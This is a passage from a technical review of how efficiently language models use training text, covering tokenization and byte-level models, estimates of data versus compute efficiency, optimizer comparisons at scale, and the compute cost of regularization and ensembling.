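A model can also use a larger vocabulary for input than for output. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary tokenizer but changed how the model represents its input. For each token, the model looks up and adds together three vectors, one for the token itself, one for the pair of tokens ending there, and one for the last three tokens. It still predicts the next ordinary token. The paper's comparisons therefore used equal numbers of bytes and tokens. Compute was nearly equal too, because looking up a vector takes very little arithmetic.

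With 12.8 million extra entries in its input vocabulary, a 1-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary model's training loss with 5.7 times fewer tokens. On five benchmarks, it matched the ordinary model with 2.6 to 3.9 times fewer. The ordinary model trained on 1 trillion tokens. At that scale, Allen-Zhu measured a much smaller multiplier, 1.4, for Canon layers.

Most of this gain probably comes from the extra parameters. At the end of training, the loss was 0.14 lower than the ordinary model's. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, limited data accounts for only about 0.085 of the loss of a model that size trained on 1 trillion tokens, so even unlimited text would not have closed the gap. The ordinary model was limited by its parameter count, which the lookup table greatly increases. In a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the table added 26 billion parameters, and the average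 benchmark score rose by only 0.7 points.

The saving in text is likely to be smaller for a model that already has enough parameters. It could also shrink when a model trains repeatedly on the same text, since a table of word sequences may make memorization easier, but the experiments did not test this.

### Models that read bytes

A model can read bytes directly, without a tokenizer. This makes the input sequence four or five times as long, so most byte-level models group bytes before the main layers process them. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) starts a new group wherever the next byte is hard to predict. With compute held equal, its models matched those with tokenizers at up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training text. This shows that a large model can work without a tokenizer, but it doesn't show that removing the tokenizer reduces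 the amount of text needed for training.

H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide text as part of its training. Trained on the same number of bytes, it had fewer bits per byte than a BPE transformer on code, and on Chinese it did so only after about 25 billion bytes. Chinese has no spaces to guide a tokenizer, which may be why learned divisions help there.

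Models that read bytes in fixed-size groups do worse than models that use BPE tokens. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models with about 350 million parameters each on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, with compute matched to within 2 percent. The BPE model scored 0.916 bits per byte, compared with 0.963 for a model that grouped bytes in fours. The gap had more than halved since the 2-billion-byte point in training. Each result comes from one run.

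The study also shows how easily passage length can distort a comparison between models. On code, the BPE model scored 0.600 and the byte model 0.656 (lower is better) when both had the same preceding text. When the BPE model had to process passages longer than those it was trained on, its score worsened to 0.843, which would have made the byte model look much better.

Byte models do better than BPE models if they can use more compute. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared the two with equal parameters, from 200 million to 3 billion, and about the same amount of text. The byte models predicted text better, but the BPE models did better in separate tests with equal compute. Running the BPE models' layers four times on each token closed most of the gap at equal parameters, so most of the byte models' advantage seems to come from extra computation, which looping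 can provide while keeping the tokenizer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, describe the same trade-off for code, where byte models learn more than BPE models from equal data but less from equal compute. They tried to combine the advantages by giving a model 90 percent of its training samples as tokens and the rest as bytes. At 14 billion parameters and roughly equal compute, this model was trained on 22 percent less text than the BPE model and scored slightly higher on two programming tests, by 1.2 and 1.4 points. Smaller models trained this way mostly did worse than BPE models.

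### Repeated and scarce text

Shorter tokens should become more attractive when text is scarce, because their main drawback is the compute they require. But the experiments above do not compare byte models with BPE models over many passes through the same text. The evidence is better on splitting repeated text differently in each pass. BPE-dropout does this by randomly skipping some merges, so "river" might be one token in one pass and two in the next.

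Chai and Xiong tested BPE-dropout on repeated text with 45-million-parameter models. It raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte after four passes, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after 16. The loss after 16 passes with BPE-dropout was still 0.064 higher than after four passes without it, so at that point it was limiting overfitting rather than helping the model learn more from the text. The models were trained without weight decay or ordinary dropout, which would probably have prevented some of the same overfitting.

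*Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) reports that BPE-dropout helped most with small datasets. The tests used 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte of text and encoder models, which analyse text rather than generate it. Vocabulary size also matters more for small models. In a 47-million-parameter model from *Wieszcz-XIX*, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take up 30 percent of the parameters, while one of 8,000 takes up 10 percent.

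### Languages that tokenizers split finely

The same content takes more bytes in some languages than in others, partly because each letter takes two or three bytes in many scripts. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models for six languages, with learned grouping and equal compute.

| Language | Bytes for the same content (English = 1) | Best bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
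| English | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.96 |
| French | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0.46 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 8.1 | 0.34 |

Hindi's bits per byte are low because its text takes more bytes, not because it is easier to predict. Multiplying it to account for the extra bytes gives 0.88, close to the English figure, and the other languages fall between 0.84 and 0.96. Bits per byte is therefore a fair way to compare tokenizers on the same text, but not to compare languages.

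Common tokenizers, including those of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, split Vietnamese and Hindi into much shorter tokens than the best values in the table. Longer tokens would reduce the compute needed to train and run models in these languages. The experiments held compute equal, not the amount of text, so they do not show that a model would need less Hindi text.

Splitting text into smaller tokens also distorts estimates of how much text exists. A passage that takes 1,000 bytes in English is 250 tokens at 4 bytes per token. The same passage in Hindi takes about 2,600 bytes, which is 650 tokens at the same rate and more if the tokenizer splits Hindi more finely. Counting tokens therefore overstates how much content is available in languages like Hindi relative to English.

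## How do gains in data efficiency compare with gains in compute efficiency?

Most estimates of progress in language models measure how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The newer model can need less compute because it has fewer parameters, trains on fewer tokens, or both, but only training on fewer tokens helps a developer who is short of text.

Estimates of the annual gain in compute efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 10-fold. The gain in data efficiency is much less certain. One study's figures imply about 2.5-fold a year, but the margin of error includes no gain at all. The Chinchilla rule, an important source of compute savings, increased the amount of text that models need.

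### Separate rates for parameters and data

Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their published perplexities on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older benchmark. They assumed that better methods work like a yearly increase in parameters and data. If g_N and g_D are the yearly gains, then after t years

effective parameters = N × g_N^t

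effective data = D × g_D^t

These replace N and D in the Chinchilla law, so the predicted loss falls over time even if the model and the dataset stay the same size. Because compute is about 6ND, the yearly gain in compute efficiency is g_N × g_D. The times that parameter efficiency, data efficiency and compute efficiency take to double are then related by

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If parameter and data efficiency each doubled every 16 months, compute efficiency would double every eight months. In the preferred fit, compute efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

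Under these assumptions, a developer aiming for the same loss a year later needs g_N times fewer parameters and g_D times fewer tokens. The effect is different for a developer who keeps the same compute budget and aims for a lower loss. Since compute-optimal training divides growth about equally between parameters and tokens, the number of tokens changes by a factor of roughly

√(g_N/g_D)

A fourfold gain in parameter efficiency doubles the amount of text needed for a fixed budget, which would bring the exhaustion of public text closer. A data-efficiency gain of the same size halves the amount needed.

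In the preferred fit, better methods shrink the data term of the loss by about 3.6 percent a year and the parameter term by about 0.4 percent. The fitted exponents are very small, so even a slight reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in data. The coefficients imply that data efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year and parameter efficiency by 1.06.

Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95 percent interval for the yearly reduction runs from −0.2 to 8 percent for the data term and from −5.8 to 3.2 percent for the parameter term. The combined rate is better established because the errors in the two rates offset each other. When the researchers refitted the law to random samples of the models, fits with a higher rate for data had a lower rate for parameters.

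Other versions of the fit in the paper's appendix divide the progress very differently. These yearly gains follow from their coefficients:

| Version of the fit | Data efficiency | Parameter efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 2.5 times | 1.06 times |
| With a floor on the loss | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Allowing for similarities between models from the same paper | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Counting repeated tokens in D | 23 times | 0.6 times |

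The last row is implausible because it implies that models became much worse at using parameters every year. Even at the preferred rate, the text needed to reach a given loss would have fallen more than 3,000-fold in nine years, far more than any experiment has found.

The overall rate may also be too high. The method assumes all developers have equally good techniques in any given year. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, discusses this critique in a later review for Epoch AI and writes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

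### More text, better text or better use of text?

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each change contributed to the improvement between pairs of models. They used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one change over every possible order of making the changes. The starting models include a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads text one token at a time, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an improved RNN.

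| Starting model, compared with GPT-3 | More parameters | More data | Parameter efficiency | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, 2012 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM, 2016 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 9.3% |
| Transformer, 2018 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Data efficiency contributed more than parameter efficiency in all 12 of the paper's comparisons. But these percentages come from the same fit as the yearly rates, so the split between data and parameter efficiency is just as uncertain.

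Ho and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish more efficient use of text from higher-quality text. If developers switched to a cleaner corpus and needed half as many tokens, the fit would show a doubling of data efficiency, even if they had discarded most of the web to make that corpus. The main fit also omits the number of passes over the data, so any benefit from repetition appears as better data efficiency.

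A similar analysis of computer vision found the opposite. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu studied about 100 models that classify ImageNet photographs. Better algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of four to 25 months. According to a summary by Epoch AI, more than 75 percent of this progress came from using compute more efficiently, and only a minority came from using data more efficiently.

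Language and vision may differ in this respect, but the language estimate is so imprecise that the contrast is weak evidence that they do.

### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer and replaced components such as the optimizer, normalization and position encoding with older versions, one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference.

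Together, the tested improvements made the transformer only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times. The total gain was still less than 100-fold after including other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, tokenizers and better datasets.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. They estimate a total gain of 3,360 times from all the changes they studied, at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers and adopting the Chinchilla rule.

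That total relies on extending the LSTM curve to about 100,000 times more compute than in the experiments. Changing the difference between the fitted exponents by 25 percent in either direction, with the loss measured at 10^16 operations held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Ho and colleagues had estimated a much smaller gain of 7.2 times for the transformer itself, with an interval from 3.3 to 46.

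The transformer probably reduced the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and the models they compared them with on 40 tokens per parameter. At that fixed ratio, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a 29-fold reduction in compute implies about 5.4 times fewer tokens. This estimate is rough because the experiments did not vary tokens and parameters separately.

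The Chinchilla rule had the opposite effect. Under the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, developers spent most of any extra compute on parameters. The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use to compare the two rules give these figures:

| Training rule | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Chinchilla, same loss | 3.2 billion | 182 billion | 3.5 × 10^21 |
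| Chinchilla, same compute | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Relative to the Kaplan rule, the Chinchilla model needs 3.7 times less compute but 4.2 times as much text to reach the same loss, so its data-efficiency multiplier is about 0.24. The table uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. With the corrected constants, the model needs about 2.4 times less compute and 3.2 times as much text.

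The Chinchilla rule counts as an algorithmic improvement, but a developer who adopts it will use up the available text sooner. The gains from both changes also grow with compute, and developers who increase compute usually train on more text.

The choice of baseline affects the measured rate of progress too. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of two, so the measured growth is zero. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the choice of baseline distorts AI companies' own measurements much less, because the companies probably measure progress every few months.

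### Progress with the same text and model size

A 2026 analysis by the same group comes closer to measuring pure data efficiency. It examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on a fixed corpus. It estimates that the compute needed to reach that loss fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026.

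With the number of active parameters fixed, the formula C ≈ 6ND implies that most of this saving came from training on fewer tokens. But a rate of 1.6 is probably too high for larger models. A model this small is limited by its parameters, so anything that helps it use them better also reduces the tokens it needs. Contestants may also have found tricks that work only at this size.

Adding the estimated effect of better corpora and better use of them raises the rate to about 2.2 times a year. But the evidence for this part shows how easily a saving in compute can hide the use of more unique text. By one estimate, the largest version of GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, or about ten passes over a dataset of roughly 10 billion. Andrej Karpathy later matched its HellaSwag score with less than 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. He used less than a third as many training tokens, but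 up to three times as many unique ones.

### Better corpora and better recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026, Patel and Han (2026) compared corpora and model recipes directly. They chose a representative public corpus and training recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations.

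The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, and the newest included UltraFineWeb, which a classifier had selected from a much larger crawl. Because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different corpora, Patel and Han measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

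Better corpora reduced compute by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, and the two effects were mostly independent. A simple model that adds them explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

The 12-fold gain comes from training on better text rather than using text more efficiently. In compute-optimal training, it corresponds to about 3.5 times fewer training tokens, not counting the web text that filters discarded. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is closer to data efficiency, but it also includes better use of parameters. If parameters and tokens contributed equally, the amount of text needed would have fallen by a factor of about 1.9 in six years.

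Other comparisons suggest that better corpora bring a smaller gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite the DataComp-LM experiments, in which DCLM-Baseline gave a tenfold efficiency gain but most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Those experiments used 10 to 1,000 times more compute than Patel and Han used for their largest models.

Patel and Han doubt that their result applies to the largest models, which may benefit from almost any text and would have to repeat a strictly filtered corpus dozens of times. They also point out that many improvements to models make very large training runs possible without saving compute in small ones, so an experiment at 10^19 operations would miss much of the value of such improvements.

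They did not test model-generated text. If such text can't replace fresh writing, they expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, because developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In August 2025, Beren Millidge argued that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compared Qwen3 (2025) with Llama 2 (2023). The two models have very similar architectures and training methods, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributed the difference mostly to Qwen3's dataset, which is larger and closer to the tasks developers care about. Developers also use models to generate exercises and pay experts to write examples.

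In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho agrees that data explains much of the progress but doubts that it explains all of it. Some studies still found very rapid gains after trying to exclude models trained on generated text or on other models' outputs. Ho concludes that better data matters, and so do methods whose benefits grow with scale.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. measured loss, while Millidge mainly discussed benchmark scores and practical abilities. Training on math exercises can greatly improve a model's math without helping it predict ordinary web pages. Gundlach et al. also did not compare datasets experimentally, so the part of the 22,000-fold gain they cannot explain is not an estimate of data's contribution.

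In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of how nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the original training cost. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the hardware and 8 to better data. These are guesses chosen to match the total, but they show that a large role for data is consistent with today's training costs.

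Others accept Millidge's argument but reply that companies can keep producing the data they need, so a shortage of web text need not stop progress. Producing data this way mostly adds to the stock of text. Examples written by experts are new human text. Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a lot of compute, but the stronger model still had to learn from human writing.

### Recent progress at the largest developers

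More recent estimates of gains in compute efficiency are higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Ho's own best guess, which includes training after the initial text-prediction stage, is ten times less each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Neither estimate separates savings in tokens from savings in parameters.

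Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

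Models trained with the same amount of compute can use very different amounts of text. With 10^26 operations, a developer could train a dense model with 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters on 167 trillion tokens, which is a large share of the estimated stock of public text. Algorithmic progress that makes smaller models more capable could therefore increase the demand for text even if compute stays the same.

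Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, in response to similar figures from OpenAI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then. The loss is now falling about seven times faster, which shows that pretraining is still improving rapidly. But the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods, more compute, more text or text that is more similar to the test.

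The evidence on unique tokens is much weaker than the evidence on compute:

| Study | What it measured | Years | What it suggests about unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for the same loss, halving every 8.4 months | 2012–2023 | About 2.5 times fewer a year, but possibly no saving; includes better text |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for the same accuracy on images, halving every nine months | Up to 2022 | Most progress saved compute, not data |
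| Gundlach and colleagues, transformers | 29 times less compute than LSTMs at the lower of two losses | LSTMs to modern transformers | Perhaps 5 times fewer |
| Gundlach and colleagues, Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times less compute for the same loss | 2020–2022 | About 4 times more |
| NanoGPT speedrun analysis | 1.6 times less compute a year with the same corpus and model size | 2019–2026 | Up to 1.6 times fewer a year for a small model |
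| Patel and Han | Compute for the same benchmark score: 12.0 times less from corpora, 3.7 times less from recipes | 2019–2025 | Perhaps 2 times fewer from recipes; no measured saving from corpora |
| Epoch AI | About 6 times less compute a year for the same capability | Recent models | No separate estimate |
| Kaplan | Training compute, capability and loss at Anthropic | Recent years to 2026 | No separate estimate |

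## Do gains found on small models hold at frontier scale?

Most measured data-efficiency multipliers come from models with under 2 billion parameters. Frontier models can have trillions, and developers train them on tens of trillions of tokens. Researchers seldom test a method near that scale. By Allen-Zhu's figures, one run with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and a fair comparison requires several runs.

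Small-scale gains often shrink in larger tests, though some hold and a few grow. The most thorough tests concern optimizers, where claimed twofold savings fell to between 1.1-fold and 1.4-fold after researchers properly tuned the standard method. The savings from strong regularization and ensembling are harder to reproduce at frontier scale. These methods suit models with far more parameters per token than frontier models have, and using the best recipe at 15 trillion tokens would take about 1,500 times the compute of the largest existing training runs.

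### How optimizers differ

An optimizer is the rule that a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of text. For every parameter, the program first calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. AdamW, the usual optimizer, then updates each parameter w separately:

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients.

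Most parameters belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Newer optimizers such as Muon and SOAP make use of this structure. Muon collects the averaged gradients for a whole matrix into a matrix M, which factors as

M = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon changes the parameters in proportion to U × Vᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. Weak but useful directions then get as large a step as the few that dominate the gradient.

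### Tuning the baseline

Papers introducing new optimizers typically claimed to speed up training by 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW, mainly by counting the tokens each needed to reach a given loss. With fresh text and a fixed model size, the ratio of AdamW's token count to the new optimizer's is also a data-efficiency multiplier.

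For models with up to 520 million parameters, the study tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. Training used one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Each multiplier comes from a curve fitted to AdamW's losses at the same model size.

Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3, and tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best multipliers were much smaller:

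| Parameters | Best multiplier over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | Up to 1.4 |
| 300 and 520 million | About 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | About 1.1 |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon no longer improved benchmark scores over AdamW. After training on 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 67.0 percent and the AdamW model 67.2 percent. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW for a 7-billion-parameter model trained at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters.

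Earlier replications had similar results. In 2021, Narang and colleagues reimplemented many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour and colleagues compared methods for speeding up training and, according to Wen and colleagues, also found that AdamW remained competitive when properly tuned.

An untuned baseline can make a gain appear to shrink with scale when it is actually growing. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both methods used the same settings, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much compute as this version. After each was tuned separately, it needed only 1.03 times as much. As models grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, the difference in loss fell from 0.035 to 0.024 bits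 per byte at shared settings, but rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 after tuning. However, the two larger sizes had only one run per setting, and all these models are tiny.

### Larger tests of optimizers

Part of the decline that Wen and colleagues measured may come from how settings change with model size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider. Muon and SOAP kept an advantage of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when these rules were used, but the advantage quickly disappeared under incorrect rules.

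*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the researchers who found the decline, reaches a similar conclusion. It replaces weight decay with a rule called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 over AdamW, compared with about 1.1 for ordinary Muon, and the gain grew with longer training.

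They also trained models with 8 billion parameters on 159 billion tokens, and the Hyperball model finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, that difference would correspond to a multiplier of about 2, which is suspiciously high compared with the result at 1.2 billion parameters. They chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter models by hand, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain part of the difference.

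NVIDIA's test is the largest of these. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. At the same batch size, the model trained with Muon had a lower loss than the one trained with AdamW and scored 58.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 54.5 percent. Their average coding scores were equal. With 72 billion parameters, 8 billion active, and 1 trillion tokens, the Muon model again had the lower loss, but it scored 4.5 points higher on coding and 3.3 points lower on mathematics.

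These results show that Muon can still help at about 5 × 10^22 operations, but they don't give a multiplier. The researchers transferred learning rates between optimizers instead of tuning them separately, and used the same weight decay for both. The results also don't directly contradict the prediction for 7 billion parameters, which assumed 20 tokens per parameter. NVIDIA's models were trained on 1,000 and 125 tokens per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that the advantage of optimizers like Muon grows with more tokens.

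Large developers have adopted the Muon optimizer. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as trained with it. Microsoft used AdamW for its MAI-Base-1 model but Muon for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. These choices suggest that Muon is useful at scale, though it may save compute or make training more stable rather than reduce the amount of text needed. Khona and colleagues found that Muon still trained well with batches so large that AdamW did worse.

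A lower pretraining loss may also not lead to a better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining text, AdamW models outperformed Muon models after fine-tuning. Larger models reached this reversal at fewer tokens per parameter, so Muon's advantage may not hold for developers who overtrain large models.

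### Other ways to lose a gain

**A larger model may learn the same skills without the added technique.** In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, training first on artificial sequences stopped helping once models had a billion tokens of natural text, presumably because they learn the same skills from ordinary writing.

**The best method can change with the amount of text per parameter.** In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP overtook it at higher ratios. However, an optimizer's lead in loss can narrow without the amount of text it saves shrinking. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports that Muon's lead over AdamW narrowed to 0.017 as a 130-million-parameter model trained on up to 50 billion tokens, about 19 times the Chinchilla amount. By the refitted Chinchilla law, AdamW would still need about 20 percent more text to close that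 gap, because loss falls so slowly by then.

**A trend across a few small models can fail to hold at the next size up.** Xin used the best settings at the two smallest sizes to predict the best settings at the third. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, and using them would have raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, which is up to 40 percent of the real difference between the methods at that size.

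Even the ranking of two training mixtures can reverse as models get larger. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) compared a mixture rich in science and mathematics with one rich in code. At 5 billion active parameters, the model trained on the science mixture predicted scientific text better. At 23 billion, the science mixture led early in training, but the code mixture overtook it midway through a run of about 20 trillion tokens. The researchers suspect that the larger model ran out of new things to learn from two science sources that were good but repetitive.

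**Gains can overlap.** In a public contest to reach a fixed loss in the fewest steps, Hyperball reduced AdamW's total from 5,625 steps to 4,875. Muon needed 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, although adding Hyperball made its final loss very slightly lower. Multiplying the separate savings from Muon and Hyperball would therefore overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they combined a decade of improvements to language models.

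### Too much text per parameter

Strong weight decay and ensembling reduce overfitting, so they help most when a model is large relative to its unique text. The largest models that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had 1.4 billion parameters, which gives them 0.14 unique tokens per parameter.

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, which has about 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens from a corpus of 29.2 trillion unique tokens. That is about 840 unique tokens per active parameter, or 30 per parameter overall. Both ratios matter because Jha and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models with more total parameters overfit more. Each training step used 134 million tokens, so the whole dataset from Kim and colleagues' main experiments would last less than two steps.

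Scarcity was uneven even within that corpus:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Code | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.06 |

Methods for training on scarce text could therefore already help with mathematics, while general web text was not yet scarce for this model. Microsoft found that 15 percent dropout improved results in its smaller test models and used it for the full run, so some extra regularization seems useful even now. Weight decay stayed at the usual 0.1 for most parameters.

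This will change if developers spend more compute on larger models without finding more text. Mohri and colleagues use a figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations for the largest existing pretraining runs. That is enough compute to train a dense model with about 280 billion parameters on one pass through 300 trillion unique tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the public stock. Such a model would see 1,100 tokens per parameter. Reaching one token per parameter with the same data would take 5.4 × 10^29 operations, which is about five years away if compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

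A developer with only 15 trillion usable tokens could reach that point much sooner. The same 5 × 10^26 operations could train a 5.6-trillion-parameter model for one pass over those tokens, at 2.7 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that models with a similar ratio began to overfit after about four passes. Such a model would be expensive to run, which is the main obstacle today and the reason developers usually choose smaller models and more text.

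### The compute bill

The best recipe that Kim and colleagues actually trained on 200 million tokens was the ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. If each model makes 16 passes over the text, the total compute is

5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (16 × 2 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations

One compute-optimal pass over the same text, with a 10-million-parameter model, takes 1.2 × 10^16 operations, about 11,000 times less.

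The figure of 16 passes is inferred by doubling the eight passes of the best single model, because doubling worked well for ensembles of smaller models. If each ensemble member made only eight passes, training would take half as much compute.

The table shows how much compute several recipes use and how much they would need at 15 trillion tokens if the ratio of compute stayed the same. A compute-optimal pass at that scale takes about 6.8 × 10^25 operations.

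| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Multiplier over the standard recipe | Compute, relative to one optimal pass | Operations at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 600 million parameters, 4 passes | 1 | 240 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| One regularized model, 300 million parameters, 16 passes | About 1.5 | 480 | 3.2 × 10^28 |
| One regularized model, 1.4 billion parameters, 8 passes | 2.1 | 1,100 | 7.6 × 10^28 |
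| Three models, 300 million parameters, 16 passes | About 2.3 | 1,400 | 9.7 × 10^28 |
| Five models, 1.4 billion parameters, 16 passes | 3.75 | 11,000 | 7.6 × 10^29 |

At 15 trillion tokens, the last recipe would require training an ensemble of five models with 105 trillion parameters each. The ensemble uses about 47 times as much compute as the standard recipe in these experiments. Comparing it with a single optimal pass makes the method look worse than it is, because the standard recipe already uses 240 times as much compute as that pass.

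Training a single well-regularized model is the least compute-intensive way to keep much of the gain. It would use at most a tenth of the full ensemble's compute and still save up to half the text. Mandal and colleagues' q0 method matched an ordinary ensemble with 4.6 times fewer passes. If that saving held at frontier scale, it would reduce the full ensemble's compute to about 1.7 × 10^29 operations.

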